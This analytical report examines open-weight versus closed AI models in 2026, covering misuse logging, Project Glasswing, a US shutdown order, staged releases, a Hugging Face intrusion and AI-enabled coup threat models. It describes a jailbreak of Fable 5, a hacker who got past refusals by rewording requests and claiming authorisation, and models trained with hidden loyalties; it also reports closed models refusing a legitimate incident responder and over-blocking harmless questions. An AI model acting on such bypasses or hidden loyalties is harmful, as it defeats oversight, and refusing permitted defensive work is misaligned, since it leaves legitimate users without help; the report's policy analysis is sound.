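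Providers also decide what to publish. Anthropic has reasons to look vigilant and to portray rivals without safeguards as dangerous, but it also has a reason to hide embarrassing failures. Many other providers publish little or nothing about misuse, so a company that investigates thoroughly can have a worse reputation than one that doesn't investigate at all.

### Does logging deter attackers?

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, written shortly after GLM-5.2's release in June 2026, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argued that closed models deter attackers, an advantage that counts of banned accounts don't measure. Saxe compared using a closed model to hiding in a panopticon, a prison in which a guard can watch every inmate. Even an attacker who gets past the safeguards leaves a record of methods, goals and targets, which investigators may read later. Saxe thought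 this risk had kept many attackers from making full use of AI agents.

Saxe thought GLM-5.2 removed the risk. It was the first open-weight model widely regarded as capable of working independently on long tasks, and an attacker could run it privately on eight chips in a warehouse. Saxe expected criminals to start selling each other access to such models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. He concluded that governments should worry less about keeping the best models from attackers and more about getting them to defenders.

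The known cases do not support the strongest version of this argument. Chinese and Russian spies used Claude even though they have a lot to lose from exposure and could presumably afford their own chips. CrowdStrike's four groups still relied mainly on Claude in a period that ended about two months after GLM-5.2 came out. Many Grok users publicly asked for undressed pictures under their own account names. They apparently did not expect anyone to act on the record, and a log that nobody acts on is unlikely to deter people.

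However, these cases cannot disprove a weaker version, because anyone deterred by logging will not appear in the logs, and anyone who moved to a private model in June has probably not been caught. Attackers also tried to avoid identification. One of CrowdStrike's groups reached Claude through a Chinese reseller, and others used stolen keys. This suggests that they minded being identified more than being recorded. These methods protected them only partly, because the logs still contained their work. Anthropic could reconstruct the activist's month of attacks even though the activist used other people's keys.

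Convenience may matter more to attackers than secrecy, as it did with PGP in the 1990s. A reader of Saxe's post similarly suggested that attackers had not made more use of DeepSeek's V4 models because large models are hard to run privately and hosting companies may monitor their customers. If so, attackers will move to open models in large numbers once somebody sells a capable one as an easy, unmonitored service, as Saxe predicted.

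The number of attackers deterred by logging will remain a guess until somebody publishes better data. After banning a group, a provider could work with security companies to see whether the group's attacks stopped, slowed or continued with another model. Police who seize hackers' computers could record which models they find there, including those whose use no provider can see.

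## Case reports from 2026: restricted release, shutdown and staged release

In 2026 Anthropic and Z.ai each held back a model because it was so good at hacking, and the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. That summer, a company under attack found that closed models would not help it investigate. Each of these events happened once and can't be rerun with a different decision. A single case can still prove that something is possible, and some of these cases produced figures that help judge how well a decision worked.

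### Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to organisations it had selected, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave the model to more than 40 other organisations. It wanted them to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers got a model of similar ability.

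The partners quickly found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May. The network company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6.

The update did not give the number of these 10,000 flaws that the partners had fixed. It gave fuller figures for a separate project, in which Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source programs. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Security experts, mostly from independent firms, checked 1,752 of those rated serious and found that 90.6% were real flaws and 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them.

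Fixing the flaws was much slower. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the programs' maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

| Anthropic's open-source findings | Reported to maintainers | Known to be patched |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws, 22 May | 530 | 75 (14%) |
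| Flaws of any severity, 2 November | 5,087 | 629 (12%) |

The May figure was early, since people who find a flaw customarily give the maintainers 90 days before publishing it. The November figure, from Anthropic's page tracking its reports (Anthropic, 2026), is harder to excuse. Many of the 5,087 reports were recent, but *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that Anthropic had already made 1,596 of them by 22 May, so the 90 days for those had passed by the end of August. Even if all 629 known patches were for these early reports, about 61% of the early reports would still have had no known patch in November.

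The true share is probably somewhat lower, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But the security company VulnCheck found several patches that seem to have come out before Anthropic reported the flaws, so somebody else may have found those flaws first.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. CAISI's tests show that it was better at exploiting them, which is a different skill. His complaint about secrecy is partly fair. Anthropic cannot describe unfixed flaws without helping attackers, but it could safely publish the number its partners have fixed.

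Anthropic alone decided who got the model. According to the website mythos.one, the power, water, health care, communications and hardware sectors were underrepresented among the first recipients. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200.

Being left out of the programme mattered less to some organisations than to others. A hospital that runs Microsoft's software benefits when Microsoft fixes it, as long as the hospital installs the update. But a hospital that wrote some of its own software could not use Mythos Preview to check it. One partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, which a bank outside the programme could not have done.

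Wider access, however, would not have solved the main problem, a shortage of people to check and repair code. Companies using Opus 4.7, a weaker model that Anthropic sold openly, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic said they were fast largely because they were repairing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promised to shift its support gradually from finding flaws to fixing them.

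### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either version to foreigners. The main dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

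| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order on voluntary government vetting of advanced models |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm in Washington | Anthropic receives the letter, then disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
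| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The letter covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for all customers within hours. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

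The letter did not explain the danger in detail. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) gives the government's side as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The partner was Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power.

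Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and the model had found a few minor, known flaws. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same ones. In one case Fable 5 had also written code that exploited a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5.

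If these results are right, the order prevented very little misuse, because Kimi K2.7 is an open-weight model that foreigners could download. Anthropic was defending its own product, so its tests deserve some suspicion. But it named the models it had used, so the government or Amazon could easily contradict its results.

Many people suspected that the order had another motive. Kahn (2026) recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Dean Ball could not tell whether officials were punishing Anthropic or were extreme about national security. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were.

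The German broadcaster DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. This counts somewhat against the theory of a grudge, although Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

### The terms of return

The two models came back on different terms. Fable 5 returned to everybody, with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic admitted that the classifier would also block harmless programming requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users soon complained that the model also refused basic biology questions.

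Access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, was restored first, but to far fewer people. The letter of 26 June exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said these partners were American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. It was still negotiating with the government over access for its other partners, including those abroad. Anthropic had chosen which defenders could use its best model before June, but now the government also had a say.

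Anthropic also promised to tell the government about serious jailbreaks, provide computing power for its research, and let it test important new models before release. Anthropic announced these commitments in the same post as the end of the shutdown, though some continued earlier cooperation. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. That is a much vaguer standard than passing a security test.

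Ten days before the shutdown, the administration had chosen a gentler approach. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) describes an executive order that let officials examine an advanced model for up to a month before release if its developer agreed. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government has no proportionate remedy for a problem it discovers after a model's release, such as the power to order a company to fix one jailbreak within a week while the model keeps running.

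One case proves that the US government can cut off users worldwide from a hosted model in an evening, without a hearing or published evidence, but it is little basis for predicting how often this will happen. The government reversed its decision in less than three weeks. The criticism it received might make officials more careful next time, but they may also have learned that a letter can be enough to make a company act.

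### Is using a hosted model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department can send such a letter without consulting the public. Mayer Brown identified two legal grounds for this one. The first is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation meant to keep goods and technology from military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia, which makes it a strange basis for restricting every foreigner, including Canadians.

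It is harder to say whether a company exports anything when a foreigner types a request and gets an answer. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this covers ordinary use of a model, because the user never sees the weights or the source code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

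The government might reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities through distillation. *Harvard Law Review* compares this to working out a program's source code from its object code, the form that a computer runs. An engineer can do this with a lot of work, yet the rule on foreigners in the United States exempts object code. By that reasoning, the possibility of distillation alone should not make using a model an export.

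The department's own opinions also make its position harder to defend. The ones that let Chinese companies rent restricted chips cover remote use of software too, and Mayer Brown notes that they were still on the department's website. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act because members thought the department lacked this power.

Rozenshtein offers a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include hacking tools. If Fable 5 gave a foreigner working attack code, the answer could be the export. But the letter restricted the models, not particular answers, so the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, a point the two sides disputed. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible but unsettled. The critics seem to have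 the stronger case, at least against a ban this broad.

Export law fits weights much better, because weights are the technology itself. But *Harvard Law Review* notes that the regulations have an exemption for software that is already widely available, so an American company that had published its weights might be able to claim it. The law may therefore give the government more power over a model before its release than after.

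Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, used Fable 5 and sued the government on 23 June. It asked the court to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, and there has been no public sign of a ruling. Until a court or Congress settles whether such orders are lawful, the next company to get such a letter will have to obey it or risk a penalty.

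### What users lost, and what they could download

GLM-5.2 became available within days of the shutdown. Sivesind's *Alert* (2026) dates the release to 13 June, while The Context's *GLM-5.2 Ships Its Weights* (2026) reports on 16 June that the weights were out and that the model had been announced earlier without them. People who had just lost access to Fable 5 could soon download a model that no government could switch off.

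Most customers had an easier alternative in Opus 4.8, which was still running and did better than GLM-5.2 on CAISI's hacking and programming tests. A customer who switched to it lost some quality but kept a working service. The shutdown lasted nearly 30 times as long as Amazon's outage of October 2025, but probably did much less damage to the average customer.

Switching could be complicated. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), another law firm's briefing, warned companies that their sales software or programming tools might be calling Fable 5 without staff realising. Companies would have to find and reroute these connections. Even then, a company might have promised its customers to test a replacement model first, or not to send their data to another supplier.

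Competitors soon used the episode in their marketing. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare. Palantir, an American defence contractor, recommended open-weight models to customers who wanted to "control their fate". Advertisements like these show what companies think customers fear, but they are not evidence of how many customers switched.

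Security workers lost more than most users, because the best closed models were especially useful to them. The think tank CEPA argues that the order, meant to stop attackers, hurt defenders. Saxe told the newsletter ChinaTalk that the government should have allowed the models' release sooner. In his view, defenders had used AI to fix tens of thousands of flaws, while attackers mostly still tricked people or used known flaws.

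CrowdStrike's four groups fit Saxe's description of attackers, because they exploited no new flaws. His figure for defenders is far above the 629 patches Anthropic knows of, but it presumably includes repairs that companies made privately. Saxe recently co-founded a security company, so he may gain from wider access to such models. He proposes an organisation to track how attackers and defenders use AI, which would let officials check claims like his before their next decision.

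### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.ai chose a much shorter restriction for GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on 14 August, it promised to publish the weights two weeks later and to test and strengthen the safeguards in the meantime. Axios reported that selected security partners got access in controlled environments. The public could not yet download the model but could pay to use it on Z.ai's servers, where the company could still watch for abuse and fix problems.

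The weights came out on 25 August, three days early, according to noze. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, have no planned date for opening their most capable hacking models to everyone. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that organisations have to register to use them.

Eleven days was almost certainly too little time to fix the flaws Z.ai and its partners had found. On 18 August their public register listed 2,436 findings, 1,097 of them serious, in 269 open-source projects. Z.ai had disclosed 53 of the 2,436, or about 2%, and was keeping the rest secret, according to noze. Maintainers had typically needed two weeks to fix the serious flaws Anthropic reported. At that pace, a typical patch would have arrived after the weights were released even if Z.ai had reported every flaw on the day of the announcement, and users would still have had to install it.

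These numbers may make the situation look worse than it was. Some of the flaws Z.ai was keeping secret may already have been patched, and some maintainers may have learned of theirs earlier, because Z.ai credited the findings to its GLM models in general. Not every finding is a real flaw, either. In an earlier experiment with other AI models, 759 crashes led to only nine confirmed new flaws after human review. More than half of the findings in Z.ai's register came from one company, Clouditera Security, and it is unclear how carefully the company checked them.

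Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, which may help more than a short delay. Z.ai was less successful at keeping control after the release. The full model's licence requires hosting companies with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue to pass a security review before they offer the model to others. These companies are probably already the best at monitoring their customers, and a criminal can ignore a licence. The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash has no such condition. By 2 September Hugging Face had counted 94,403 downloads of the full model and 441,348 of Flash, though one user can account for many downloads.

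The delay still set a useful precedent. Z.ai accepted that a model could be too dangerous to publish on the day it was finished, and gave defenders a warning. But the more important adaptation window began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Glasswing's partners started work. The partners had about 20 weeks before an open-weight model of similar ability was available, and Z.ai's delay accounted for less than two of those weeks.

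Nobody can count the attacks that these weeks prevented, but researchers could estimate part of the benefit by testing GLM-5.3 on the versions of Firefox and other programs from before Glasswing. They would measure how many of the flaws that the partners fixed it can find and exploit, leaving out flaws that were public before Z.ai trained the model, since it might have memorized them. If it found most of the rest, the restriction probably gave the partners time to fix flaws that attackers would soon have been using. If it found hardly any, those flaws would have been fairly safe from GLM-5.3 anyway, though perhaps not from its successor.

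### The defence of Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally with weakened refusals broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and then had to work out what the intruder had done.

Closed models' safeguards hindered Hugging Face's response to the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first sent the attack records to leading models through commercial APIs. The records were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face concluded that such safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

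Hugging Face also used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The model helped to establish the order of events, identify the passwords and keys involved, and separate real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. None of the stolen credentials in the records had to leave its systems, which would have been an advantage even if the closed models had agreed to help.

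It is less clear how much this affected the outcome. Hugging Face does not say how long the refusals delayed it. GLM-5.2 helped the company understand the intrusion after its own AI-assisted monitoring had already detected it. Hugging Face's business is also hosting open models, so it had a reason to report this part of the incident, although it was frank about its own security failures.

Better arrangements with the providers might have avoided the problem. Since the spring, Anthropic had let security professionals apply to have some of its safeguards lifted, and OpenAI had a similar programme. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme only after the attack (OpenAI 2026). A company that has not applied in advance can hardly wait for approval while an intruder is in its network. Hugging Face advises having a capable model ready to run in-house before an emergency.

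The June order may have made things slightly worse, because Fable 5 had returned two weeks earlier with a classifier that blocked harmless requests more often. But the safeguards on Opus also blocked Hugging Face, so the new classifier cannot have been the only cause.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a dishonest user who fared better, a low-skilled hacker in Addis Ababa who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged ten violations. Each time, the hacker reworded the request and insisted that the work was authorised. The two cases involved different models, so this is not a fair test of either, but both show that a provider who reads only the text of a request learns little about who is asking. Stricter filters would probably have blocked Hugging Face again and made the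 hacker reword a few more requests, so checking users' identities would help more.

In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) called the episode a clear example of how open models make cyber defence easier "and thus increase safety". He accused closed developers of exaggerating the dangers of open models to win regulation that would protect their business. Ng sits on the board of Amazon, which sells access to both open and closed models.

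Ng is right about this defence, but his conclusion does not follow from it. GLM-5.2 was useful because it would process attack commands regardless of who sent them, and attackers value it for the same reason. Determining whether such models increase safety overall would require comparing all the defenders they help with all the attackers they help. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

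The case is stronger evidence for letting defenders keep their own model, though this is easier for some than for others. Hugging Face already had specialists and suitable hardware when it was attacked. A hospital in the same position would probably have had to find a hosting company first and decide whether it could send that company its stolen passwords.

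## Economic and institutional evidence: who holds power under each arrangement

When Hugging Face was investigating its intruders in July 2026, it had a model that no provider could take away. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights is in the same position. But power over AI also includes the power to set prices, and some researchers fear that a small group with exclusive access to advanced AI could take over a state. Open weights clearly limit what companies can charge for routine work. They protect users from losing access less than their supporters suggest, and they would probably be a weak defence against a coup.

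### Power over prices

Three American companies that mostly sell closed models receive most of the money businesses spend on using AI. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures' annual report, *2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had 69% of this spending in September 2026, up from 50% a year earlier. In the narrower market for API access, Anthropic had 55%, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%.

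Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. The squares of these three shares alone total 4,067, compared with 2,770 for the same companies a year earlier. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has a reason to present the company as the winner. Its estimates also draw on a survey of only about 400 American decision-makers.

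Open-weight models account for a much larger share of use than of spending. Some of the best data come from gateways, services through which developers send requests to many models. MIT Sloan describes a study by Nagle and Yue of one gateway, OpenRouter. Vercel (2026) publishes monthly figures for its own gateway, and *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports those for August. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) gives figures from Databricks, a data company that runs a gateway for large businesses.

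| Source | Period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Sloan, on OpenRouter | May to September 2025 | About 20% | About 4% |
| Menlo Ventures, American businesses | September 2026 | 19% | 4% |
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | Just under 4% |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | Nearly 9% |
| Vaughan-Nichols, on Vercel | August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| Blake, on Databricks | July 2026 | 7.3% | Not given |
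| Blake, on Databricks | November 2026 | 30.9% | Not given |

By October the open-weight share on Vercel had passed 70%, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026). Gateways attract people who want to switch between models, as Nagle points out about OpenRouter, and OpenRouter handled only about 1% of the world's spending on running AI models. Menlo's 19% is therefore probably closer to the share at a typical business. But gateway figures miss models that companies run on their own machines.

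Price explains most of the difference between the two columns. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！*, reports Menlo's estimate that a million tokens cost an average of $0.13 from an open-weight model and $0.70 from a closed one. At those prices, the open-weight models' 19% of tokens should account for about 4% of spending, which is what Menlo found. A year earlier, the open-weight price was $0.45, according to 财联社's *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026).

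Closed developers cut some of their prices after strong open-weight models appeared. In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which nearly matched the best American models at a much lower price. On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of its smallest GPT-5.6 model by 80% and its middle one by 20%, but left the largest model's price unchanged, according to The Standard's *OpenAI slashes prices of smaller models amid rising AI spending scrutiny*. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5.

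OpenAI credited its price cuts to more efficient systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). That may well be true, but a company without competitors could have kept the savings. The pattern also fits competition, because OpenAI cut prices most where cheap open-weight models are good substitutes and not at all where those models are weakest. In June, before Kimi K3, the price per token of the best closed models on Vercel's gateway had risen by about 12%.

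Customers can also pay less per token by switching to cheaper models, even if no model's price falls. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that the average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell by 23.2% in August. The open-weight share of tokens rose from 36% to 56% that month. If open and closed models had each kept their July prices, this shift would have lowered the average by about 23%, so switching can explain the whole fall.

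However, a model with a low price per token can cost more per task. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated that Opus 4.8 completed a typical business task for about $2.56, while the model with the lowest price per token cost $5.83 because it failed more often and people had to deal with the failures. Businesses seem to have noticed, since they still spend most of their AI budgets on closed models. The analyst Nick Patience nonetheless argues in *Patience on AI* (2026) that open-weight models can set the price without winning market share. This is probably right for work that many models can do, such as sorting customers' emails, but much less so for the hardest programming.

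Spending on open-weight models is also very concentrated. American businesses spend 61% of their open-weight budget on Moonshot's Kimi models, 15% on DeepSeek, 11% on Z.ai's GLM, 7% on Meta's Llama and 3% on Alibaba's Qwen. The squared shares add up to 4,125, about the same as for closed models. But the maker of an open-weight model has less power over its price, because other companies can usually host the same weights for less. The Next Web attributes the low Chinese prices partly to cheap electricity and partly to companies accepting thin margins to win customers. If Moonshot tried to recover its losses by charging more for an existing model, customers could move to another host.

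### Who can cut users off

A closed provider can withdraw a model or quietly make it worse for some users. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic used a weaker model to answer requests that looked like distillation and didn't tell the users, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). AI researchers objected, and within days Anthropic apologised and began to show users when it switched models. A provider cannot do this to an open-weight model on a user's own machine, but a company that hosts open-weight models can also secretly substitute a cheaper one.

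| Who might cut a user off | Closed model | Open-weight model from a host | Open-weight model on the user's own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Can end access within hours | Can only withhold the next version | Can only withhold the next version |
| A hosting company | Can end access if it serves the model | Can ban the customer, who can go elsewhere | Has no control |
| A government | Can order the developer to end access | Can order hosts in its own territory to end access | Has to find the machines or restrict new chips |

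Foreign governments worried about losing access to American models before the order of June 2026. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, Ball recalled officials and campaigners abroad who feared that an American president might get angry with a country such as Brazil and switch off public services that relied on American models. He called open weights an "insurance policy". The June order made this fear look reasonable, because it cut off worldwide access to two Anthropic models in an evening.

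Running a very large open model as insurance is expensive, though. Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2 and wants more funding for such work, told Ball that running one as a proper service might take 80 servers full of H100 chips and cost $100,000 a day, or over $36 million a year. This was an off-the-cuff estimate for a model that did not yet exist, and smaller models cost much less. In October Meta released Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion weights that can run on two Mac Studio desktop computers, according to Patience. An office could run it that way, but a health service with thousands of employees would still need a data centre.

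A country that builds its own data centre still depends on a few chip suppliers. Almost all AI computing power comes from a single manufacturer in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity. But owning chips delays the effects of a cut-off. If the United States stopped selling chips to Brazil, the chips already there would keep working for years, giving the government time to negotiate or find another supplier.

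Several countries have tried to reduce their dependence by training their own models. According to Mozilla, a public consortium in Switzerland trained one on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. A university institute in the United Arab Emirates also trains open models. Lambert expects more countries to follow, since a mediocre closed model gives a government little influence, while an open one may at least attract users. But he thinks the Swiss effort is hampered by staff turnover and because consortia move slowly.

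These national models are far behind the best ones. By one count that Hedlin cites, American developers produced 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese developers 35, while France and Britain produced one each. So a European government that wants to run a very capable model on its own machines will usually have to choose a Chinese or American one. But a modest national model can be enough to translate documents or answer questions about benefits, and the government can keep it running whatever happens abroad.

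### Relying on Chinese releases

Chinese developers receive 89% of American businesses' spending on open-weight models, according to *美国企业支付开源模型费用89%流向中国* (吕, 2026). It also reports that, by 1 November 2026, Chinese models had processed more tokens than American ones on OpenRouter for 27 weeks in a row. Users who adopt open weights to escape dependence on America may therefore end up depending on China for new versions.

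The Chinese government could stop these releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, gives several reasons why it has not. Free models win goodwill for China and customers for its cloud companies, and they undercut American rivals. They also suit companies that lack the chips to serve every user themselves. Webster doubts that officials fear dissidents will use the models, because the authorities already monitor China's internet closely. He thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests would be more likely to change their minds.

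In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through an app, website or programming interface. It exempts technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk reported that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

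The exemption reassures people who already have a Chinese model, though no export rule could retrieve their copies anyway. It offers less assurance about the next model, since officials can refuse even a simplified licence. China may never withhold a model this way, but the draft makes it easier to do so.

If Chinese releases stopped and no one replaced them, existing users would fall behind gradually. Mozilla estimates that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can, and that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. On that trend, someone who kept today's best open-weight model for a year could give it tasks only about an eighth as long as the best closed model could then handle. Other developers would probably fill some of the gap. Hedlin wants the American government to help by promising tens of billions of dollars to developers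 whose open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety.

### Could a small group seize a state?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a few people take over a country, even an established democracy. Anyone attempting a coup today needs the help of many soldiers and officials, who may refuse. The August 1991 coup in Moscow, for example, failed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do the work of these soldiers and officials, coup leaders would no longer need their help.

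Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could help people seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only the leader. Someone at an AI company could train hidden loyalties into models that the government and army later adopt. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

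The argument depends on several premises:

1. AI becomes capable enough to replace most of the people whose cooperation a coup requires.
2. A small group controls enough of this AI, along with the chips to run it and some way of using force.
3. Nobody who would resist has comparable AI or discovers the plan in time.
4. Neither the AI's training nor the rules of the company or government prevent the group from using it this way.

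The first premise is the most speculative, because AI that writes excellent software cannot yet police a city. A group would also need weapons or robots that obey the AI, or would have to persuade enough armed people to follow it. The second premise is easier to imagine. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, notes that training a leading model costs billions of dollars and that the few companies that can afford it use their newest models before anyone else does. Konwinski co-founded Databricks, which benefits when businesses use many different models, but his point about cost is hard to dispute.

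Open weights bear mainly on the third premise. If the public has models only a few months behind, journalists, courts, opposition parties and other companies could use them to find hacked systems or work out what the group is planning. This would help most while AI improves at a steady pace.

A lag between closed and open-weight models that is harmless today could become decisive if AI speeds up its own development. Suppose the best closed models double in ability every 5.5 months and open-weight models trail by six months. The closed models are then a little more than twice as capable. If closed developers' research became five times as fast and open-weight developers still took six months to catch up, the closed models would be about 44 times as capable. Both figures simplify ability to a single number, and open-weight developers might speed up too, which would make the gap smaller.

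Access to chips might matter even more than the lag. A group with 100 times as many chips as its opponents could run roughly 100 times as many copies of the same model. It could also order hosting companies to shut down before it acted. Open weights would not stop a president whose robot army already obeyed only the president. They also would not reliably expose a hidden loyalty in a model, because nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to rule one out.

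Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* presents closed models' steady lead of about six months over open ones as reassuring, because companies with safer closed models would have time to prepare for dangerous open ones. That lead would be just as useful to a company or government with bad intentions. *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* similarly argues that weaker open models might avoid the safety problem but would not fix the concentration of power. An open-weight model capable enough to be a strong check on a coup would also raise concerns about misuse.

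### Help for repressive states

Open weights can also strengthen governments that already oppress people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that AI surveillance and automated administration let states concentrate power, and adds that democracies are buying surveillance tools too. The essay *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* raises concerns about what North Korea, Iran or Russia could do with open models a year behind the best. These countries may never train a leading model, but they have hackers, soldiers and plenty of data about their citizens.

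Dissidents can download the same models as a government, but they usually gain less from them. A government can use a model to read millions of intercepted messages, which dissidents don't have. Webster's account of China suggests that downloading a model helps critics little when the state can identify them as soon as they try to reach an audience.

A closed provider could refuse to serve such a government. Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit, though only after journalists had exposed the unit's surveillance. Refusal would matter more to a poorer dictatorship than to China, which can train its own models. Even for a poorer dictatorship, the marginal effect is uncertain because governments could buy face recognition and other surveillance software long before they could download a good language model.

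### What the July letter asked for

In late June, before the government lifted its order against Anthropic, the Stimson Center warned that export controls and limited releases could leave AI in the hands of a few companies and American agencies. It accepted that a temporary restriction on Mythos may have been right, but wanted governments to put more effort into repairing software and strengthening infrastructure. The Trump administration had instead proposed cutting the cybersecurity agency CISA's budget by $700 million for 2027.

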